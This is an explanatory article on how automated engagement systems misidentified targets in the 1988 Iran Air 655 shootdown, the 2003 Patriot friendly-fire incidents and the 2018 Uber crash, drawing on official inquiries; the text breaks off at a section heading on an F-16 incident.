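# Misidentification disasters in automated engagement systems: Iran Air 655, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the 2018 Uber crash

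## How an automated system identifies an object and decides to act

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people aboard, over the Persian Gulf. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. On 18 March 2018 a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

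Each event involved an automated engagement system, a machine that finds objects with sensors, helps classify them, and then acts or prepares an action for a person to approve. According to a common summary of the three cases, each system worked as designed, but on an object that a person or machine had misidentified.

The official inquiries give the summary some support. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote that Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, "functioned as designed". According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with its rules for self-defence. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental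 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber's system withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design".

To test the summary, one has to know which tasks the designers gave the machine and which they left to people. This division differed considerably between the three systems, although all of them go through roughly the same steps.

### From an echo to a label

A Patriot battery consists of a truck-drawn radar, a control station and up to eight launchers. It detects an approaching aircraft when the radar sweeps its sector and picks up an echo. The computer then links successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one detected object's position, speed and course over time. From then on, the crew work with a symbol on a screen. A track can exist without a real object. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an engineering psychologist who worked on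 the system over 35 years, traces the F/A-18 shootdown to a ballistic missile track that radar interference had produced.

The next steps are classification and identification. Classification assigns the tracked object to a type, such as fighter or ballistic missile. Identification labels it as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Many writers use "identification" for both, which causes problems only when one is right and the other wrong. U.S. Army doctrine from December 2020 keeps them separate and places both after building a picture of the airspace and before judging how great a threat each track poses.

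Because radar supplies no photograph, Patriot's software classifies an object largely by its flight profile, which includes its speed, height and heading and whether it is climbing or diving. Programmers enter criteria for each type of object in advance, and the software labels any track that meets them. An anti-radiation missile, which threatens the battery by homing on its radar emissions, descends toward the radar. An aircraft approaching a nearby runway may do the same for a while. The broader the criteria, the more aircraft fit them, and the Ministry of Defence found Patriot's very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. Until someone fires, the software may reclassify an aircraft if it turns or levels off.

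Aegis left it to its operators to identify the type of aircraft. Its radar detected and followed aircraft, and its consoles showed an operator the track number, course, speed, altitude, range and any transponder code. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify aircraft type, and that the decision remained "a matter for human judgment". The ship's radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any track on the large display screens, which is how an Airbus came to be tagged "F-14". The common account that Aegis misclassified the airliner is therefore hard to support.

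### Identification friend or foe

A battery or ship can query an aircraft by radio to find out whose it is. In this method, called identification friend or foe (IFF), the query is coded and the aircraft's transponder automatically sends a coded reply. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), classes IFF as a cooperative system. Most of IFF's weaknesses come from this need for cooperation, since both ends must have working equipment and the right codes.

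Queries and replies come in several numbered modes. The Navy's 1988 inquiry uses Roman numerals and the later Patriot documents use Arabic numerals, but the numbers refer to the same modes.

| Mode | Who uses it | What a reply is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (I) | Military aircraft, unencrypted; all Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 | Evidence of a friend, if the battery holds the current codes |
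| 2 (II) | Military aircraft, unencrypted | Evidence of a military aircraft; US ships in 1988 linked one code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s |
| 3 (III) | Civil and military aircraft | Weak evidence, since any aircraft can send it |
| 4 (IV) | Military aircraft, encrypted | Strong evidence of a friend |

The U.S. Army air-defence manual *FM 44-46* shows how a crew uses the modes together, with an interrogator that reports its results as tones. The interrogator first sends a Mode 4 query, and a correct reply means a positive friend. If it doesn't get one, it automatically sends a Mode 3 query, and a reply produces a tone a second and a half long, for "possible friend". A wrong reply or none at all produces a string of short beeps, for "unknown". There is no tone for "enemy", and an aircraft that IFF fails to identify as friendly could be either friendly or hostile.

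A missing reply is ambiguous because it can have many causes. A hostile aircraft lacks the codes, and a missile carries no transponder. But a friendly transponder can also break down, and after the Tornado's loss investigators learned that certain power failures in its IFF might give the crew no warning. The interrogating side can also be at fault. The battery that fired on the Tornado had a working Mode 4 interrogator but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Pilots also sometimes fly under radio silence. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, includes a last challenge before firing, which Asia Times says draws a reply even under radio silence.

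Replies can mislead too. Iranian military aircraft in 1988 sometimes sent Mode III codes and followed airline routes, so a civil code on a civil route did not rule out an attacker. Fogarty concluded that IFF codes could not settle a decision to fire, and that Mode III was the least reliable of them. An operator can also attribute a reply to the wrong aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this happened on *Vincennes* when an operator attributed a Mode II signal from a plane on the ground to the airliner taking off. The crew were then using IFF to identify an enemy, the purpose for which it is least suited.

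Patriot also used IFF to judge what type of object it was tracking. Its software treated the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics of a hostile missile, and the British board of inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the system from classifying it as an anti-radiation missile. A single failed transponder could therefore cause Patriot to misidentify both what an object was and whose it was.

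### From a label to a launch

A label leads to action only through a response rule, the programmed or written rule that sets what to do about an object of a given class, such as fire, hold, brake or wait. For armed forces, the main response rules are the rules of engagement, the orders that set when force may be used. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* also includes a weapon control status, which sets how freely units may fire, and separate criteria for self-defence. Commanders are to write these rules for the particular theatre and bring them into force quickly, to reduce the chance of fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake. A headquarters can also direct a battery's fire shot by shot, over a data link or by voice. Depending on its orders, a battery may therefore respond to the same track with the same label by launching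 a missile or by making a telephone call.

The human check comes next, and its form depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, Patriot therefore fires only in automatic mode.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s designed to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army's original guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, a process with steps too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each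 one. Hawley objects that the mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which the crew can influence the sequence once it is running.

An older U.S. Army manual lists an identification mode, which can be automatic or manual, alongside the engagement mode, which can be automatic or semi-automatic. An operator may therefore authorise every shot while relying on the software to identify the target. How well this check catches a misidentification depends on whether the operator has another source of information and the time to consult it.

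If the operator authorises the shot, or fails to stop it, the control computer sends a launch command. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from 2000, describes what happens next. The radar picks up the outgoing missile, a two-way data link steers it near the target, and the missile's own seeker takes over the search. An operator can still abort the missile in flight, but the seeker homes on whatever it finds near the predicted point, which may not be the object the track represented.

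On *Vincennes* the last steps were more manual. Watchstanders passed their reports by voice, the captain decided, and the captain turned a firing key.

### The same chain in a car

Uber's test car carried a laser scanner, or lidar, with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras. The first stage of its software, called perception, combined their data to track each object, calculate its heading and speed, and classify it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The software then predicted where the object would go next, a stage engineers call path prediction. In a car, this takes the place of identifying whose an object is, which the software does not need to know.

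The object's class was important here because it determined what goal the software assigned to the object. According to the NTSB, the software generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, its tracking history, to project a path. If perception changed the class, the software discarded the history and started again. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either, though the software might predict a crossing from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A wrong class could therefore produce a wrong goal, and repeated changes of class also discarded the evidence of movement that might have corrected it.

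The third stage, motion planning, determined how the car responded. When an object's predicted path crossed the car's own, the software adjusted speed or steering, usually gently. It treated the situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human operator took over. If the danger remained after that second and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

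At 45 miles per hour, the top speed Uber allowed in these tests, a car covers about 20 metres in a second. Braking within the two limits, it needs roughly 42 metres to stop, so the suppressed second lengthens the total by nearly half. The same limits defined an emergency and capped the braking, so any situation that qualified as an emergency already required braking beyond what the system would apply. Unless the object moved away or the first reading had been mistaken, waiting a second could only make the situation worse.

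The operator in the driver's seat served as the human check and could take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. The system did not alert the operator when action suppression began. The car thus behaved like a weapon in automatic mode for ordinary braking, but in an emergency its design relied first on the operator, who might not know there was an emergency.

### Two kinds of error, four explanations

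A false positive is an alarm raised when there is no threat, and a false negative is a missing or late alarm about a real one. The shootdowns of the airliner, the Tornado and the F/A-18 resulted from false positives, because people or software treated harmless aircraft, and in one case interference, as an attack. The death in Tempe resulted from a false negative, because the car detected an object in good time but did not recognise a collision course until just over a second before impact.

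Measures against one kind of error tend to make the other more likely. Broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile match more missiles but also more aircraft. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. This precaution against false positives was in force when the false negative occurred.

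There are four competing explanations of the disasters. The first is that the operators failed, either by misreading usable information or by neglecting a manageable duty. The second is that they had to supervise fast automation and correct it within seconds, which nobody could do reliably. The third is that the decisive fault was misidentification, because with the right label nobody would have fired and the car would have braked. The fourth is that the rules for acting were to blame, because they led to missile launches based on doubtful labels and made the car wait a second after it had detected an emergency.

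## Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

In the summer of 1988 the Persian Gulf was both a war zone and a busy airline route. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and since 1984 both had attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. The United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 sailors, according to ADST, an American publisher of diplomats' oral histories. The United States then revised its rules of engagement and told commanders they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

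More recent events made an air attack seem likely. On 18 April 1988, during a day of fighting between US and Iranian forces, Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, and USS *Wainwright* fired on one that kept approaching after repeated warnings. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14, and possibly three, to the same airfield, which airliners also used. F-14s flew patrols from there every day up to 2 July. US intelligence warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

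Twelve airline routes crossed the southern Gulf, but US ships rarely had to challenge an airliner. Of the 150 radio challenges they issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. A crew could easily have learned from this that an aircraft they had to challenge was usually military.

Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the shootdown from the data tapes of *Vincennes* and the testimony of its crew. The tapes recorded each track's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies second by second, along with most of the buttons that operators pressed, but not what the captain and two senior officers did at their consoles. Fogarty relied largely on interviews, which began three days after the shootdown, to establish what people saw and said inside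 the ship. The tapes and the interviews conflicted so badly that he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help.

### A gun battle under an airway

On the morning of 3 July, the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* reported 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and a superior sent the cruiser USS *Vincennes* north to investigate. At about 0615 UTC (0945 in Iran), one group of boats fired on the cruiser's helicopter. *Vincennes* closed on the boats at high speed. When two of them turned towards the US ships, Will Rogers, the captain of *Vincennes*, asked for permission to engage, and the cruiser opened fire at 0643 UTC (1013 in Iran).

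The battle continued throughout the airliner's flight and ended at 0703Z. At 0650Z a round stuck in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the after gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew followed both the boats and the aircraft.

Flight 655 was an Airbus A300 on a regular service to Dubai. It took off at 0647Z, 27 minutes late. The Bandar Abbas tower told the pilot to set the transponder to code 6760 in Mode III, which civil aircraft use, and cleared the flight to 14,000 feet along airway Amber 59. The tower had previously warned airlines about fighting, but it did not warn this pilot.

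The airway was 20 nautical miles wide, and the airliner stayed inside it, a little over three miles west of the centreline. Rogers believed that airliners flew exactly along the centreline, so he considered the difference suspicious. He also found it suspicious that the aircraft was heading for his ship. But by 0654Z *Vincennes* was only one mile from the centreline, so almost any flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would have headed towards it.

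### Seven minutes

The table compares the ship's recorded data with what people in the combat information centre reported at the time or recalled afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (Z) | Recorded data | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Radar detects the aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet; Mode III, 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; the identification supervisor reads Mode III as 6675 and checks the airline schedule |
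| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots; track number changes from 4474 to 4131 | The tactical information coordinator notes a Mode III reply |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots; still only Mode III, 6760 | The identification supervisor announces Mode II, 1100, and a possible F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
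| 0652 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, about 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Rogers holds fire; one operator recalls 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then a descent |
| 0653 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,000 feet at 14 miles, 382 knots | Near 15 miles, the coordinator recalls 11,000 feet; two others recall 7,700 and 7,800 feet |
| 0654:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
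| 0654:05 | Rogers turns the firing key | |
| 0654:22 | First missile leaves; aircraft at 10 miles and 12,950 feet | The coordinator recalls 10,000 feet and falling |
| 0654:43 | Missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Several operators recall 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Rogers could have fired earlier. The task force commander had agreed that he could engage the aircraft at 20 miles if the ship warned it first. Rogers waited because the ship's sensors had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, though he knew an F-14 could attack with its radar off. He stopped waiting when it was about 10 miles away, where the ship's own missiles began to lose effectiveness. An Iranian aircraft with Maverick missiles could have fired from as far as 13 miles away.

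The launch was clumsy. Starting at 0652Z, an operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar 23 times without success, because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons or had not finished the sequence. The officer did not press the right button until three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

### How the track became an F-14

Standing orders required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the operator first gave the airliner that label as it crossed the coast, without judging what type of aircraft it was. The label was later changed to "F-14" because of an IFF reply that the airliner almost certainly did not send.

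The identification supervisor was using a remote control indicator, a unit that displayed IFF replies from one selected area. When he selected a track, the unit set a range gate around the track's position at that moment and accepted replies only from distances within the gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so an operator had to move it by hand.

According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed on the airfield. If a military aircraft on the ground answered the ship's query, its code would have appeared on the display as the airliner's.

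A ship 47 miles away would not usually pick up a signal from an aircraft on the ground. But that morning a duct had formed over the sea, a layer of air that traps radio waves and carries them much farther than normal. Analysts estimated that the duct reached up to about 485 feet, and the ship's radar data showed the same effect.

There is good evidence that the Mode II code came from a source other than the airliner. The main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only Mode III from the airliner. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only Mode III. Airbus told investigators that it had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

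It is less certain how the code reached the supervisor's display. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent it, and Fogarty could only list a C-130, an F-4 or an F-14 as candidates. The supervisor recalled seeing the code when the airliner was already at 9,000 feet, well after the gate error would have occurred. But he misremembered the Mode III code, so he may have misremembered the timing too. The range-gate explanation fits the equipment, the weather and the tapes better than any other explanation in the inquiry.

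The crew were also ready to believe the report. Several people thought they had already heard the ship's signals-intelligence room mention F-14s, although the man on duty there denied it. Within a minute of the supervisor's announcement, an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen and the captain's air-warfare adviser had reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander. The commander, whose flagship was in Bahrain, had no live data link to check it with. Crowe later argued that the captain would have had to treat an unidentified track the same way.

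The crew had two chances to correct the label. The supervisor had checked the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had left almost half an hour late. At 0651Z an officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard, but nobody changed the label.

### Warnings without an answer

The crew also treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. The inquiry's timeline lists nine radio warnings. Five were on the military distress frequency (243.0 MHz) and four on the international one (121.5 MHz). The Navy had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, so only four of the warnings had much chance of reaching the pilot. The nearby frigate USS *Sides* sent the last of those four.

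A pilot who heard the warnings might not have known they were for him. Three of the warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an Iranian fighter or an F-14. On the civil frequency, *Vincennes* hailed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed, but never the transponder code the tower had just assigned. Fogarty concluded that warnings of this kind were ambiguous. He also thought the pilot was probably not listening to 121.5 MHz, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of air traffic controllers.

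Crowe judged the same silence much more harshly, calling it "significantly negligent". In September 1987 the United States had issued a notice telling aircraft in the Gulf to listen to the distress frequencies. The investigators never obtained the flight recorder, so they could not establish what the pilot heard. A British warship about 75 miles away recorded the civil warnings, which confirms that *Vincennes* sent them.

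The ship had few other ways to reach the airliner. Another standard warning was to lock a fire-control radar on the aircraft. Rogers ordered this at about 20 miles, but the operators did not manage to assign a radar until after he had turned the firing key. The lock would probably have made no difference to the pilot, since airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it. *Vincennes* had one VHF radio, already tuned to 121.5 MHz, and retuning it to speak to air traffic control could take an hour or more. Answering a warship also carried risks. On 8 June a British Airways flight had obeyed a turn ordered by USS *Halyburton* and almost collided with another airliner.

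### Reports of a descent

Radar and the aircraft's transponder recorded the airliner climbing from takeoff until the missiles hit it. But just before Rogers fired, he heard that it was descending and gaining speed.

The report about speed was partly true. The aircraft had accelerated from 303 to 382 knots over the previous four minutes, but its speed was then steady, and the 445 and 450 knots that operators recalled were much too high. The report of a descent was wrong and contradicted the ship's own radio warnings, in which operators read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and finally 10,000 feet.

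Most of the error seems to have arisen very late. According to Fogarty, Rogers received correct range and altitude until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 0653:45Z. After that, the tactical information coordinator began reporting a falling altitude over an internal voice circuit. Rogers turned the key about 20 seconds later. The circuit is not on the inquiry's list of recorded circuits, so the exact words are known only from testimony.

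Altitude was unusually hard to check because the four large screens in front of the senior officers showed only a track's course and speed. The officers had to read its altitude from a small text display at each console. Rogers was watching the boats on his screen and relied on his adviser for the altitude. The adviser relied on the coordinator and did not check his own display.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so "eleven, ten, nine" could sound like a descent from 11,000 to 9,000 feet. The coordinator recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which fits this explanation rather well. The Navy's medical advisers proposed instead that stress had led him to see what he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfilment".

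Some of the low altitudes probably entered people's memories after the launch. The ship's air controller supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at six miles. The tapes show the airliner's wreckage passing 8,300 feet at 0655:14Z, half a minute after the hit, so he was most likely remembering its fall. This explains the 7,800-foot figure, which recurs in the testimony, but not a report that reached Rogers before he fired.

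### The reused track number

Rogers later argued that someone had read out the altitude of a different aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructs this account from interviews with Rogers and from the published inquiry.

The ships shared their tracks over a data link so that every crew could refer to an aircraft by the same number. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, and *Sides* reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. A few minutes later, an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman appeared on the link as 4474.

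According to Rogers, he then asked "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and so got data for the A-6. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes support a good deal of this. They show the change of number at 0648Z and a British ship transmitting 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft at 0651Z. During the next minute, someone at a console on *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. The testimony of one operator also fits, as he recalled the airliner being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, then descending. The airliner was at 8,400 feet at that point, but the A-6 was close to 12,000.

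The rest depends on Rogers's memory. The inquiry contains no statement from the person who selected 4474, and Dotterway could not identify the operator who answered the captain's question. A larger problem is that 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, before 0653:45Z, when, by Fogarty's reckoning, the coordinator began reporting a descent. The A-6 could therefore have started a false belief that the aircraft was descending, but nobody could have been reading the A-6's altitude under that number in the last seconds before the launch.

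Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes that crew members recalled. She separated those within 2,000 feet of the airliner's true height from the rest and found that one group climbed and the other descended, which she took as evidence of two aircraft. But the airliner was climbing, so removing the figures that match its height will tend to leave a group that does not climb. Many of the low figures also come from the final minute, and a memory of the falling wreck explains them at least as well as a second aircraft does.

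Fogarty never properly tested the idea that the reuse of track number 4474 led to the shootdown. He ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out a mix-up over 4474. The reuse of 4474 is well established and may have caused an early false report, but the evidence that it caused Rogers to fire is weak.

### What USS *Sides* concluded

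*Sides* was about 18 miles north-east of *Vincennes* and followed the same aircraft on its own radar. Its crew saw the aircraft climb and read Mode III codes close to the correct one. Two crew members concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service, and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft in the last minute before the missiles hit.

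The captain of *Sides* decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane, but he did not necessarily think the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty lists the captain's reasons as the aircraft's path, which would not bring it close to *Sides*, its lack of radar emissions, past experience, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason would have mattered only if the aircraft might be an F-14.

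The comparison shows that a crew with similar data could judge the aircraft correctly at the time. But it is not a fair test of the crew on *Vincennes*, because *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards it. *Sides* had come under the tactical control of *Vincennes* a few minutes earlier, but the inquiry's timeline contains no message from *Sides* saying that its crew considered the aircraft harmless.

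### The first statements and the ship's position

The crew's misidentification reached Washington within hours. At 0719Z *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14. Frank Carlucci, then secretary of defense, told ADST that Crowe phoned him during the night with the same news and called again a couple of hours later to say he was no longer sure. By 1445Z the task force was calling the aircraft a "probable" F-14 and noting that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai.

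Crowe then told the press that an airliner had come down, but he still described its flight as the crew had. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists four of his claims that the inquiry later corrected. He had said that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor, and that electronic signals had indicated an F-14. The inquiry found that it was flying at about 440 miles per hour, climbing, inside the corridor, and transmitting a civil code.

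At least two of these errors probably came from the ship. A message from *Vincennes* later that day still gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, and its speed as 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). In his oral history, recorded years after the inquiry, Carlucci still said, incorrectly, that the aircraft had not been sending a civil code.

In warnings at 0649Z and 0651Z, the crew of *Vincennes* said the ship was operating in international waters. Fogarty found, however, that it entered Iranian territorial waters during the battle with the gunboats, though he left this out of his executive summary. He does not say when it entered, so his finding alone does not prove that the warnings were false when the crew sent them.

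The rules of engagement generally barred US ships from Iranian waters, but they allowed a ship to pursue an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. *Vincennes* could pursue the gunboats there only if they fit that description. Fogarty accepted that they had fired on the helicopter and then closed on the US ships, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible because he believed it had started the fight. At 0639Z, however, the task force commander had asked *Vincennes* to verify that the boats were not leaving. The ship replied that they were closing, and two minutes later it received permission to fire.

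## The Patriot shootdowns of March and April 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they brought about 60 Patriot batteries to protect their troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, the batteries were not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. They engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot batteries occurred in the first two weeks of the war. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, and another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

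Much less is public about these incidents than about *Vincennes*. The public documents on the Tornado are a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry and a news release from US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. For the F/A-18, Central Command released only a summary, 20 months after the shootdown. The Navy seems not to have published its own report. The Defense Science Board's full report and the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes a few phrases from the Army reports, which Hawley read while assessing the shootdowns for the Army in 2004. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, as saying that "the unclassified stuff is pretty vague".

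The classified reports may not settle everything either. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

### The Tornado's descent

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a bombing raid on Baghdad. At 0248 local time on 23 March it was about 16 miles from the base, at 17,938 feet, and the pilot had just begun to descend. A Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

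The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen displayed it as one heading directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The interceptor was a PAC-2, the older of the two types in use, which explodes near its target.

The RAF board thought that these criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed as it continued its approach, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

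Early reports put some of the blame on the aircrew. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said the Tornado had reportedly failed to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The RAF board found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to the base. This finding does not establish where they crossed the border, but the board criticised the procedures rather than the crew. It noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the procedures had accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations and the range of their missiles.

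### Why the Tornado did not answer

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, and it worked. An RAF unit with Rapier air-defence missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

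The board concluded that the power supply to the IFF had most likely failed without giving any warning in the cockpit. It rejected the idea that the navigator had turned the transponder off, deliberately or by accident. Some news accounts had said that the crew never switched it on. Procedures existed for returning with a broken transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

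The board also counted the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The codes could have helped only if the Tornado was still able to reply in Mode 1, which it would not have been if the power failure had disabled every mode. The board was much more definite that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot.

The codes may have been missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a non-working IFF if they had had a better picture.

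This battery was an extreme case of a common problem. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks. Even a battery's link to its own battalion, its closest connection, was sometimes weak.

### What the two governments found

The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the RAF board found |
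|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They were too broad for the threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles | They were not robust enough to stop a battery from misclassifying a friendly aircraft and firing at it in self-defence |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | The battery lacked communications equipment and a wide view of the airspace |
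| The battery's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routes and airspace control | Planning and communication had broken down, and return procedures ignored the batteries' positions |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The board did not rank these factors. Five concern the battery and how the Army used it, but the British also accepted faults on their own side. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure sets off a cockpit warning.

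Central Command published a much narrower explanation. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. Both governments agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the British board treated those rules as part of the cause.

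A British coroner, Andrew Walker, was harsher at an inquest in October 2006, reported in BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticised the placing of an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path, and said its crew had been inadequately trained. The RAF board had described the same crew as "fully trained". The two judgements may both be right, since the board also found that the training had concentrated on generic threats. The crew could have completed all of it and still have been poorly prepared for a false alarm over Kuwait.

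### One minute or ten seconds

It is uncertain how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board estimated about one minute. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds, as an example of how little time Patriot crews have against ballistic missiles. The example is odd because the report also says the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

Neither source specifies the point from which it measured the time. The minute may be how long the crew could have waited before an incoming missile reached them, and the 10 seconds may be the time between the system's prompt and the launch. If so, the crew used only a small part of the time they had, which would fit the board's view that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But this is a guess, and if 10 seconds was all the crew had, they could hardly have done more than send the IFF query and act on the result.

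### The F-16 that fired back

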